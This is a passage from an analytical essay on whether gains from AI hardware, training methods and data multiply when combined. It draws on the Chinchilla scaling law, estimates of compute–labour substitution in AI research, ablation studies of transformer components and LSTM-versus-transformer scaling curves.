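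The argument also uses "complement" in two senses that don't quite agree. One is that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is below 1. The other is that more of one input makes further increases in the other more valuable, which can be true even when σ is above 1. If σ is 2 in the three-input example, the releases raise output from 1 to 2.96, then 5.96, then 10. Each release adds more than the one before (1.96, 3.00 and 4.04), even though economists would call these inputs substitutes. The proportional gains shrink, though, from 2.96-fold to 2.01-fold to 1.68-fold. The cutoff at σ = 1 is therefore the right test of whether gains more than multiply, but it is too strict a test of whether one release makes the next more valuable in absolute terms.

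Under Cobb–Douglas (σ = 1), when an input is merely scarce, the others still bring their usual proportional gains, and none sits idle. But if an input is missing altogether, output is zero no matter how much there is of the rest. A field with fast computers and no usable algorithm could therefore have an overhang even at σ = 1.

A delay can produce a jump under any production function, as with the manufacturer who put off replacing a 1988 computer and program, so a jump doesn't prove that inputs are complements.

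### Parameters and data in the Chinchilla law

The best-measured production function in AI is probably the scaling law from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. The result is known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they built to test their conclusions:

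$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$

Hoffmann and colleagues, using one of their methods, recommend training a model with 1 billion parameters (N) on 20 billion tokens (D). The size term is 406.4 divided by 1,148, or 0.354. The data term is 410.7 divided by 766, or 0.536. Adding these terms to 1.69, the loss that remains at any scale, gives a total loss of 2.580.

Ten times as many parameters multiply the size term by 10^−0.34, or 0.457, which cuts the loss by 0.192. Ten times as much data multiplies the data term by 10^−0.28, or 0.525, which cuts the loss by 0.255. Neither change affects the other term, so the two inputs don't interact in their effect on loss, and making both changes cuts it by 0.447, the sum of the separate cuts.

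The picture changes when the same results are expressed as compute. To convert them, one has to know how much compute a developer would need for each loss with the best possible balance of parameters and data. As in the first section, training takes about 6ND FLOP. For a fixed budget, the loss is lowest when a small percentage increase in parameters would help exactly as much as the same increase in data:

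$0.34 \times \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} = 0.28 \times \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$

Along this best path, the removable part of the loss, L − 1.69, falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.154. (That exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 divided by 0.34 + 0.28.) Turning the relationship round, the compute needed grows as the removable loss shrinks, with a power of 1/0.154, or about 6.51. The baseline has 0.890 of removable loss, so its compute-equivalent gain from any change is

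$\text{gain} = \left( \frac{0.890}{L - 1.69} \right)^{6.51}$

| Training run | Size term | Data term | Loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 0.354 | 0.536 | 2.580 | 1 |
| Ten times the parameters | 0.162 | 0.536 | 2.388 | 4.9 |
| Ten times the data | 0.354 | 0.281 | 2.325 | 9.0 |
| Ten times both | 0.162 | 0.281 | 2.133 | 94 |

The separate gains multiply to 44, but making both changes gives a gain of 94, more than twice as much. The combined gain is super-multiplicative even though the inputs' effects on loss only add. This happens because the conversion uses a high power, so as the removable loss shrinks, each further reduction takes far more compute to match.

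The 94-fold gain looks less impressive given the compute it requires. A tenfold increase in either parameters or data takes ten times the FLOP, and increasing both takes a hundred times. Ten times the parameters gives the developer only 4.9 times the value for ten times the compute, because a model that large has too little training data. Adding ten times the data recovers most of that loss. Data alone does better than parameters alone, mainly because the baseline was already somewhat short of data according to this law.

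A developer who can rebalance avoids this waste. Given ten times the compute, they can spread it over parameters and data and get the full tenfold gain. A method that makes each parameter as effective as ten also gives a tenfold gain, because they can shrink the model and use the compute saved to train it on more text. If another method does the same for data, the combined gain is the product of the two, a hundredfold. So under this law, the multiplication in the effective-compute formula holds as long as developers can move compute freely between model size and data. Complementarity matters when they can't, as when the supply of text runs out. In the example, a developer limited to 20 billion tokens could never match more than about 27 times the baseline's compute, however many parameters they added.

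### How strong the complementarity is

The 2022 argument took the Chinchilla law as evidence that parameters and data are complements, but based this on how a graph looked. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) calculated the elasticity of substitution as about 0.76. When both terms of the law have the same exponent, the elasticity is 1/(1 + exponent). Chinchilla's two exponents are 0.34 and 0.28, which would give 0.75 and 0.78 respectively, so the true figure has to lie between them. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fitted a version with both exponents set to 0.353, which implies an elasticity of 0.74 at every point.

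These are complements, but fairly mild ones, closer to Cobb–Douglas than to the minimum. Hao and Merrill still use a minimum in their own model of a profit-seeking developer, to keep the mathematics manageable. Under that assumption, when a developer has run out of data, the most profitable amount to spend on training rises with the square of the data available, so doubling the data would quadruple it. That amount falls as hardware gets cheaper, because the size of the AI model depends on the data and cheaper chips just let the firm train the same model for less money.

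The worked example also uses constants that turned out to be unreliable. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and found that the printed formula fits them badly. Part of the error comes from rounding the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by around 13 percent for a typical dataset. The original fitting procedure also stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors later confirmed. Repeating the worked example with Besiroglu and colleagues' figures changes the details but not the pattern.

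| Version of the law | Ten times the parameters | Ten times the data | Product | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 4.9 | 9.0 | 44 | 94 |
| Original fit, before rounding | 5.5 | 7.9 | 44 | 97 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected fit | 6.1 | 6.5 | 40 | 100 |

In the corrected version, the baseline is almost perfectly balanced, so multiplying both inputs by ten wastes essentially nothing. This fits *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), which explains that when the two exponents are nearly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale.

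All four runs in the example fall within the range of sizes that Hoffmann and colleagues tested. That is reassuring because *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula predicts poorly when extrapolated to much more compute. The formula is also less reliable for very unbalanced runs. Besiroglu and colleagues had to exclude five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, some of which had losses up to 70 percent higher than other models with similar compute. The unbalanced run in the example is much less extreme, with two tokens per parameter. But if the formula understates the harm from imbalance, it also understates how strongly the two inputs complement each other.

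### Compute and researchers

The liveliest dispute over complements concerns a different production function, the one for AI research itself. Its inputs are research labour and compute for experiments, and its output is better training methods. If AI systems took over the labour, its supply could grow enormously while the number of chips stayed the same. Whether progress would then keep accelerating or stall depends heavily on σ.

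Even mild complementarity could seriously limit progress. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a function with ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83). An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress about 30-fold. With equal weights on labour and compute, the ceiling is 2⁵, or 32.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from what AI companies bought. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Headcounts came from a business database, and compute prices came from rental rates for graphics chips. Wages came partly from financial statements and partly from job adverts and salary websites. Because hardly any data exist on research compute, they assumed it was always one third of training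 compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

Their method uses the price logic from the start of this section. If a lab keeps its costs down, then

$\ln \frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln \frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. The slope of a line through the data is therefore an estimate of σ. It came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. Each doubling of wages relative to the price of compute went with about six times as much compute per employee.

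But raw FLOP may be the wrong measure of what researchers need, because new methods may have to be tested on models close in size to the best existing ones, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a lab can run, measured as research compute divided by training compute. This adds training compute to the equation, and the estimate of σ drops to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that researchers and experiments can't substitute for each other at all.

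The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive, since models grew faster than chips got cheaper. The labs spent a growing share of their money on compute as its price fell, which is how buyers treat a substitute. Their spending also shifted towards experiments even though the price of those rose, as happens with a complement.

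There are reasons to distrust both estimates. Adding training compute to the equation completely changed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if the simple version were correct. The other version has worse data. It assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, so every lab has enough compute for the same number of frontier experiments every year, and one of the two inputs never varies. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this assumption could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the fit accounts for 98 percent of the variation.

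They ran several checks and describe the results as qualitatively similar. That seems fair for the experiments version, where every estimate is near or below zero. The simple version is less robust, since its estimate falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020 and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently. An estimate of 0.89 would make the inputs complements, though it is not clearly different from 1.

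Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61 between research tasks, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In that model, if AI could do half of all research tasks, unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold. At 90 percent, the ceiling would be over 360-fold, so the share of tasks that AI can do matters at least as much as σ. In a 2026 note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Whitfill and a co-author conclude that the evidence for each of the possible bottlenecks they discuss (data, compute and experiments) is not overwhelming.

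Better evidence would probably require experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how many useful innovations they produce. This would remove the need to infer σ from prices, though testing methods at the frontier would still take a frontier-sized budget.

These research estimates bear mainly on how fast a stock of methods builds up. If experiments are the bottleneck, a lab with many researchers and few chips will struggle to build up an algorithm overhang, because it can't find out which of its ideas work. None of the estimates measures whether hardware, methods and data multiply when a developer trains a model. Chips and researchers could be close substitutes in the search for new methods even if a finished method is useless without a huge training run, or the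 reverse could be true.

The Chinchilla law covers parameters and data in training but holds the training method fixed. It therefore can't show whether real methods multiply the value of every parameter or token by a constant factor, or whether two methods still deliver their full gains when used together in the same model.

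## Experiments on whether separate gains multiply when combined

To test whether two improvements multiply, a researcher needs at least four kinds of training run: one with neither improvement, one with each alone, and one with both. Few published experiments have all four. Most either remove improvements from a good system one at a time or add them to a poor one, then compare the product of the separate gains with the gain from all the improvements together. In the language-model experiments described here, the two differ by at most a factor of three, and the product is usually larger. This can be evidence that the improvements reduce one another's effects or that they increase them, depending on which system the researcher started from.

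### Four changes to the transformer

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and swapped its components, one at a time, for older equivalents. This is called an ablation, which means removing one part of a system to measure what it contributed. They then compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all of them could reach.

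| Change since 2017 | What the component does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range | 1.87 for moving it, 1.09 for a simpler formula |
| Position encoding | Gives the model the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Lets a layer compute more than weighted sums | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Sets how large the adjustments are as training goes on | Under 1.05 |

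If these gains multiplied, the four changes together would make a transformer 3.55 times as efficient. To test this, the team built a "Retro" transformer with all four changes reversed. The modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one.

They made the same comparison over a longer period, starting from the LSTM, a leading language model design before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7-fold, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. This adds little independent evidence, because both figures include the roughly sixfold gain from moving from the LSTM to the Retro transformer. Dividing both by that gain leaves roughly 3.55 and 1.33, the same figures as in the shorter comparison.

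The size of the shortfall also depends heavily on how one calculates the joint gain. The 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many runs of different sizes. According to a footnote, comparing individual training runs gives 2.7 and 5.9. The 2.7 seems fairer to compare with 3.55, since the separate gains also came from individual runs. The 1.33 is also an extrapolation, because the fitted curves start at 10¹⁶ FLOP and a loss of 5.3 corresponds to a transformer trained with about 10¹⁵. With 2.7, the product is about 30 percent too high, instead of more than two and a half times the joint gain. The shortfall in the longer comparison also shrinks. In individual runs, the step from the LSTM to the Retro transformer is worth only about 2.2-fold, so the matching product is about 7.8, against a measured 5.9.

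Gundlach and colleagues call the gains sub-multiplicative and explain them with an analogy. A Model T engine may run much worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, because the parts around it don't suit it. Swapping parts one at a time would then exaggerate what each modern part contributes. But parts that need one another are complements, and complements are super-multiplicative in the sense used so far, where each gain is measured by adding one improvement alone.

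### Adding parts and removing them

The two descriptions are compatible because removing parts and adding them measure different things. Suppose a system with neither of two improvements has an efficiency of 1. With only the first it has an efficiency of a, with only the second b, and with both j. Adding the improvements separately gives gains of a and b. Removing the second from the full system takes efficiency from j down to a, a loss of j/a, and removing the first is a loss of j/b. The two losses multiply to

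$\frac{j}{a} \times \frac{j}{b} = j \times \frac{j}{ab}$

This is larger than the joint gain j exactly when j is larger than ab. So if the losses from removing two parts multiply to more than the total, the total must be more than the product of the gains from adding them. Gundlach and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, which is a deduction from the algebra and not an experimental finding. Here are three imaginary pairs of improvements, each worth fourfold together:

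| | First alone | Second alone | Both | Product when added | Product when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complements | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 2.25 | 7.1 |
| Independent | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Overlapping | 3 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 1.8 |

If the separate effects multiply to more than the joint gain, that points to complements in an ablation study and to overlap in an addition study. The Chinchilla example in the last section fits this pattern. Adding parameters and data separately gave gains that multiply to 44, compared with a joint gain of 94. Removing each increase on its own from the larger run reduces the gain by factors of about 19 and 10, which multiply to about 200.

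With more than two parts, the rule still holds if they interact only in pairs. The product from adding times the product from removing then equals the square of the joint gain. Applied to the four transformer changes, a joint gain of 1.33 implies that adding them separately to the Retro transformer would give gains with a product of only 0.5. In other words, at least one change would make the old model worse. That isn't impossible, but it's another reason to prefer the figure of 2.7, which implies a product of about 2.1. Interactions among three or four parts could upset this calculation, so the real check would be to add each change to the Retro transformer by itself. (The ablation model's starting point is also slightly unclear. The paper describes it as identical to the modern transformer but gives it the older activation function, so that gain of 1.17 may be an addition. It is too small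 to matter much.)

Optimisers, the procedures that use a model's errors to adjust its parameters, provide some evidence for complements. The Adam optimiser helps transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used older optimisers. A researcher who had tried Adam only on an LSTM could easily have underestimated how much it would later help transformers.

Releasing an overhang adds an unused input to an existing system, so the relevant gains are those from adding it. Studies of past progress often start from a modern system and remove components instead. If the components are complements, multiplying the gains measured by removing each one overstates their combined gain, while multiplying the gains measured by adding each one understates it.

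### Seven model recipes and seven collections of text

An experiment from September 2026 compared the effects of methods and data. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the researchers picked a public model recipe (the design and training settings) and a public collection of text. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The earliest text collection is OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The latest is UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so the researchers used the average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

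At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data reduced the compute needed 12.0-fold, and six years of better recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. If these gains multiplied, the combined saving would be about 44-fold. The measured joint gain from the 2019 data and recipe to the 2025 data and recipe was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, so multiplying the separate gains gives a figure about three times too large.

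Another of their results seems to contradict this. They trained models on all 49 combinations of recipe and text collection at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then fitted a formula that adds a fixed number of points for each recipe to a fixed number for each collection. It explained 88 percent of the variation in scores. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of compute, adding points is the same as multiplying compute. The researchers conclude that the two kinds of gain are mostly independent.

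Both results can be true, because the 88 percent describes the whole grid, while the 15-fold gain compares two of its corners. The other 12 percent includes both interactions and noise, and one run per combination is not enough to separate them.

The gap between 44 and 15 could also be partly noise. It is a little over two standard deviations if the published error bars are accurate and the errors are independent. The researchers expect the true uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their error bars because they did only limited tuning of the training settings.

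If the gap is real, its meaning depends on what the researchers held fixed. Suppose they tested each collection of text with the 2019 recipe, and each recipe with the 2019 text. Those are additions, so the gains overlap, and once the new text is in place the new recipe adds only about 1.25-fold instead of 3.7-fold. If they held the 2025 versions fixed, the same numbers would mean that recipes and data are complements. They score the grid against the 2019 pair, which suggests additions, but their description of the separate gains mentions only a reference recipe and a reference collection. (Averaging each gain geometrically over the oldest and newest partners wouldn't produce a gap at all, because gains averaged in that way always multiply to the total.)

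The experiment is also very small by current standards, since 10¹⁹ FLOP is a millionth of a 10²⁵-FLOP training run. The researchers think careful filtering may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from mediocre text too. They also point out that much work on recipes made large training runs possible by keeping them stable or fitting them into memory. Small runs don't need this work, so the 3.7-fold figure doesn't include its benefits.

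### Combining smaller changes

Other recent tests suggest that whether gains multiply depends on the components. *OmniOpt* (2026) compares optimisers and tries two refinements to one called Muon. On a standard transformer with a billion parameters, either refinement alone brought perplexity, another measure of prediction error, to 13.64, and using both brought it slightly lower, to 13.58. On Gated DeltaNet, a different architecture, each refinement helped alone, but their gains were no longer additive. *Muon* (2025), a small study of the same optimiser, describes the optimiser's gains as multiplicative with those from changes to the architecture, and reports that the full combination did best on every measure. That result doesn't establish that the gains multiply, because the full combination could also do best if the gains partly overlapped.

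Counting a shared benefit twice can also make combined gains seem to fall short of their product. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) studies models with extra layers and a connecting step that has two parts, normalisation and injection. Near 10²⁰ FLOP, a model with only the extra layers was about 1.08 times as efficient as the ordinary one. Adding one part of the connecting step raised this to about 1.17 to 1.19, and adding both raised it to 1.34. Multiplying the two single-part results, at about 1.18 each, gives 1.39, which is above the measured 1.34 and would suggest that the gains overlap. But both results include the benefit of the extra layers, and counting that only once lowers the product to about 1.29, slightly below the measured figure. This assumes that the model with only the extra layers is a fair baseline for the connecting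 step, and the differences are small enough that they could easily be noise.

Experiments with very small gains can't show whether gains multiply. Fortune (2026) describes an experiment in which Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent run 700 tests on a small language model over two days. The agent found 20 useful changes, which together made a larger model train 11 percent faster, or about half a percent each. Twenty gains of half a percent come to 10 percent if they add and 10.5 percent if they multiply, a difference that would be hard to detect in a training speed test.

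### When the supply of text is fixed

Research on how to use plentiful compute when text is scarce provides cleaner evidence. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) limited their main experiments to 200 million tokens. They compared using extra compute to train a larger model with using it to train an ensemble, which is a set of separately trained models whose predictions are averaged.

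| Setup | Loss |
|---|---|
| One model with 300 million parameters | 3.57 |
| One model, as its size grows without limit | 3.43 |
| Models with 300 million parameters, as their number grows without limit | 3.27 |
| Both without limit | 3.17 |

Only the 3.57 was measured directly, and the other three are limits estimated from fitted curves. The separate improvements of 0.14 and 0.30 add up to 0.44, while the joint improvement is 0.40. Each improvement can also be converted into the amount of extra text that would have brought the same benefit. Using the relationship between data and loss that Kim and colleagues report, larger models are equivalent to roughly 1.5 times the data and ensembles to 2.4 times. These multiply to about 3.5, while the joint improvement is equivalent to about 3.3 times the data. In an addition test like this one, that small difference would mean the gains overlap slightly.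 However, it is within the error, because the estimated limits vary by up to 0.02 between repeated runs, which is equivalent to about 7 percent in data here.

Kim and colleagues also varied the amount of text, from 200 million to 1.6 billion tokens. Compared with a standard method, their best combination of methods, which includes better protection against memorising the text, was worth at least five times the data at every size. If gains from methods and data multiply, the gain from better methods should stay constant as data grows, as it did here over an eightfold increase. This is probably the best evidence that the two multiply, although it concerns only the quantity of text, not its quality, and assumes unlimited compute.

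Tuning affects the results of tests like these. With the settings that worked best for a single model, the limit for ensembles was 3.34. It fell to 3.27 when the researchers gave each member more passes through the text and less protection against memorising it. Reusing the single-model settings would have underestimated the gain from ensembling, and the same mistake could make almost any pair of improvements look as if they overlap.

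Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, combined three techniques for training many related models on the same 100 million tokens. Their baseline, an ordinary ensemble of eight models, already used the text about 10 times as efficiently as a reference method. The new combination raised that to about 12 times with the same number of passes through the text. Increasing the passes from 256 to 960 raised it only to 12.9, which illustrates how little extra compute can add when data stays fixed. The study's figures cover all three techniques together, so they don't show whether the techniques' separate gains multiply.

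### Records that multiply by construction

Training speed contests seem like an obvious place to check whether gains multiply, since they publish every improvement in order. METR (2026) analysed one in which contributors train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold improvement. METR attributes a 6.7-fold gain to ideas imported from elsewhere, 3.0-fold to adapted ideas and 1.6-fold to new inventions.

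Those three factors multiply to about 32, which equals the total apart from rounding, but they would do so however strongly the ideas interacted. Each record starts from the one before, so the ratios between successive records always multiply to the ratio between the last and the first. An idea worth 10 percent as the fortieth record might have been worth 30 percent, or nothing, as the fifth. The list also omits good ideas that saved no time because they clashed with an earlier record.

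Everyone in the contest uses the same chips and text, so it mainly tests methods. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach tries to include hardware and data by comparing the cost of training GPT-2 in 2019, about $50,000, with the $672 cost of a 2024 replication. Hardware accounts for roughly a tenfold saving and better choice and use of data for a threefold saving, which leaves a little over twofold for everything else. Like Byrnes's split of the later $73 replication, this divides a known total into factors, so they multiply to that total automatically. Gundlach also thinks some of the estimates could be wrong by a factor of four.

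### Old and new programs on old and new computers

The clearest experiment on hardware and methods comes from outside machine learning. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, 2020) ran old and new programs on a computer from 1999 and another from 2019. The programs solve satisfiability problems, which means they determine whether a logical formula is true for some assignment of true and false to its variables. Each program had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems.

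| Program | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer | Gain from the new computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 | 3 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 | 23 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 | 56 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 | 82 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 | 92 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 | 118 |

The new computer helped every new program more than it helped any old one. On average, the old programs solved 53 problems on the old computer. New hardware alone raised that number by a factor of 1.5, and new programs alone raised it by a factor of 1.8. Both together raised it by a factor of 3.6, which is more than the product of the separate gains, 2.7, so the two inputs look like complements.

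The ranking of the three new programs also reversed between the two computers. MapleSat19 was the best on the new computer and the worst on the old one, where it barely beat Grasp, a program 23 years older. Someone testing only on the old computer would have chosen the wrong program for the new one. Memory may be one reason, since the 1999 computer had 1.5 gigabytes and the 2019 computer had 128.

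Part of the effect comes from counting solved problems, which works like the thresholds described earlier. A faster processor might speed up every program equally, but Grasp could still solve almost no more problems if the ones it failed on would have taken it years. For any single problem, the speed gains could still multiply, as they did for Grötschel's planning model. The count shows that faster hardware helped more with better programs, but it doesn't show that the speed gains failed to multiply.

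### All three inputs together

None of these experiments tests every combination of hardware, methods and data. The one from September 2026 comes closest, with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it tests every pairing of recipe and text at only one of those budgets. A minimal test would cover all eight combinations of an old or new recipe, old or new text, and a small or large budget. With several runs of each, researchers could measure how much each input contributes when added to the old system and when removed from the new one. They could also check whether combining all three has an effect that the interactions between pairs don't explain. The test would be feasible at these scales, because the September researchers have already trained 49 combinations at a single budget.

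## New methods that are worth more on more hardware

If a new method saves a larger share of the compute in large training runs than in small ones, its compute-equivalent gain grows with the size of the run. This makes it a scale-dependent improvement. Releasing the method and more hardware together then yields more than the product of what each would yield alone, so a fixed product is the wrong model. On Ho's graph, the new method's line is steeper than the old one as well as further to the left.

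The best-studied example is the switch from LSTMs, which read text one token at a time, to transformers, which process a whole passage at once. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues trained both designs at a range of sizes and fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each reached at each level of compute. They took 1.9 as the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. The curves for the modern transformer and the LSTM are

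$L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + \frac{86.2}{C^{0.093}}, \quad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + \frac{39.7}{C^{0.067}}$

To get the compute-equivalent gain, suppose a transformer trains with C FLOP, and ask how much compute an LSTM would need for the same loss. Setting the two losses equal gives

$C_{\text{LSTM}} \propto C^{0.093/0.067} = C^{1.39}, \quad \text{gain} = \frac{C_{\text{LSTM}}}{C} \propto C^{0.39}$

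Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its advantage about 2.4 times larger. We can also use the curves to compare all four combinations of old and new hardware with old and new methods. In the table, the new hardware provides a thousand times more compute, and the last column shows how much more compute an LSTM would need to match each result.

| Setup | Loss | Gain, in LSTM compute |
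|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 10¹⁶ FLOP | 5.26 | 1 |
| LSTM, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 4.02 | 1,000 |
| Transformer, 10¹⁶ FLOP | 4.70 | 15 |
| Transformer, 10¹⁹ FLOP | 3.37 | 220,000 |

The separate gains multiply to 15,000, and the joint gain is about 15 times that. (The results at 10¹⁹ FLOP are extrapolations.) The interaction is much smaller when measured in loss, where the separate reductions add to about 1.8 and the joint reduction is 1.9.

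The size of the excess also depends on the unit, because the two lines aren't parallel. If a lab starts from an LSTM budget and measures how much compute a transformer would save, the gain grows as compute to the power 0.28, or 1.9-fold for each tenfold increase. Counted in transformer compute, the joint gain in the table would still be super-multiplicative, but it would exceed the product about sevenfold instead of 15-fold.

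### From an eightfold gain to a 352-fold gain

Gundlach and colleagues report a 7.9-fold gain at a loss of 5.3 and a 29-fold gain at a loss of 4.4. They estimate a 77-fold gain at the compute levels of 2017, when the transformer appeared, and a 352-fold gain for an early transformer at 2023 levels, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

These figures come from more than one curve. The formula above describes a modern transformer and would give a gain of about 3,600 at 2023 compute. The 352 is for the Retro transformer, which lacks the later improvements and has an exponent of 0.089 instead of 0.093. The lower exponent reduces the gain to about 1,300. The calculation behind the 352 also assumes that developers divided their compute badly between parameters and data, which reduces the gain by another factor of 3.7.

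The drop from 3,600 to 1,300 shows how much a small difference in exponents matters over a long extrapolation. Such a difference may also matter for the changes made to transformers since 2017, which Gundlach and colleagues treat as a 1.33-fold gain at every scale because the two exponents are so close. If the difference of 0.004 is real, that gain would roughly double by 2023.

The final result is the same whether the hardware or the transformer arrives first, but the order affects the size of the last jump. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a post from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes an imaginary method that is worth threefold if found today and 100-fold if found later, when training runs are larger. The LSTM figures provide a rough example with real numbers. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.1-fold a year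 for the compute in notable models. At that rate, the transformer's 77-fold gain in 2017 was worth about three years of growth. If nobody had found the transformer until 2023, and LSTMs had kept growing at the same pace, its arrival would have been worth four to five years.

### A better split that needed more text

The factor of 3.7 comes from a change in how developers divided their compute between model size and training text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law under which a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times larger on only 1.9 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla law of 2022, both should grow by similar amounts. Later work traced Kaplan's error to the use of small models, a warm-up period that didn't change with scale, and a parameter count that left out part of the model.

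Gundlach and colleagues assume that the Chinchilla law is correct and calculate what following Kaplan's rule would have cost. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their formulas give two very different models:

| Rule | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 2.22 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 373 billion | 2.12 |

By following the Chinchilla split, a developer could reach the first model's loss with 3.7 times less compute. This gain also grows with scale, because Kaplan's rule leaves larger models increasingly short of data. The gain is close to 1 near 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, where the two rules roughly agree, about 1.2 at 10²⁰, and more than 7 at 10²³.

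This gain required almost nine times as much text but no new architecture. A developer who had only 43 billion tokens, and didn't want to repeat them, would have gained nothing from learning the better rule. For developers who could easily collect more, the extra text was a data overhang that a finding about scaling released.

Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how many developers ever followed Kaplan's rule, so the 3.7 is a hypothetical penalty for following it, not an estimate of what developers actually lost. The calculation also uses the Chinchilla constants as originally published, which fit the data poorly.

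### Five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments

Gundlach and colleagues combine these gains with a twofold gain from another design change and estimate that methods improved 3,360-fold in total by 2023. The move to transformers and the better split account for 88 percent of this on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold improvement over the same period, so a factor of about 6.5 remains unexplained.

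The experiments behind this were tiny. The largest transformer had 29 million parameters and the largest LSTM 20.5 million, and the final experiments took three days on eight V100 chips. By the 6ND rule, the biggest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, five orders of magnitude below the 2023 level. Even the 29-fold gain seems to involve some extrapolation, because the LSTM's curve doesn't reach a loss of 4.4 until about 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. In a review for Epoch AI, Ho calls the extrapolation heroic and notes that the strength of scale dependence might itself change with scale.

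To test the total, the team made the gap between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents 25 percent larger or smaller, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total then ranged from 485 to 35,860, and in every case most of the progress came from the two scale-dependent changes. This range isn't a confidence interval, because the team chose the 25 percent. That change shifts an exponent by only 0.0065. An earlier study that the team cites found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106 for transformers alone, a spread about twice the size of that shift.

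The statistical error on the fitted exponents is at most 0.001, so the main risk is that the LSTMs could have been tuned better. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs. The team tuned the learning rate, which controls the size of each training update, separately for each design, but admits that a thorough search for the best settings at every size might improve how LSTMs scale.

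*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) checks the transformer's gain without extrapolation, using the translation results in the paper that introduced it. On English to French, a small transformer trained with 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP did at least as well as the best single rival, which had used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. A larger transformer performed about as well as a group of rival models that took roughly 50 times its compute. The gain of 20- to 50-fold is somewhat below the extrapolated 77, but the rivals included convolutional models, which may have been stronger than a plain LSTM.

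A modernised LSTM scales much better than the old one. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, using up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The modernised LSTM reached a lower loss than a standard transformer with the same compute, across almost five orders of magnitude of compute. Some of that advantage probably comes from the long passages they used, since a transformer's compute rises with the square of the passage length. Several of the researchers work for NXAI, a company that helped develop the design.

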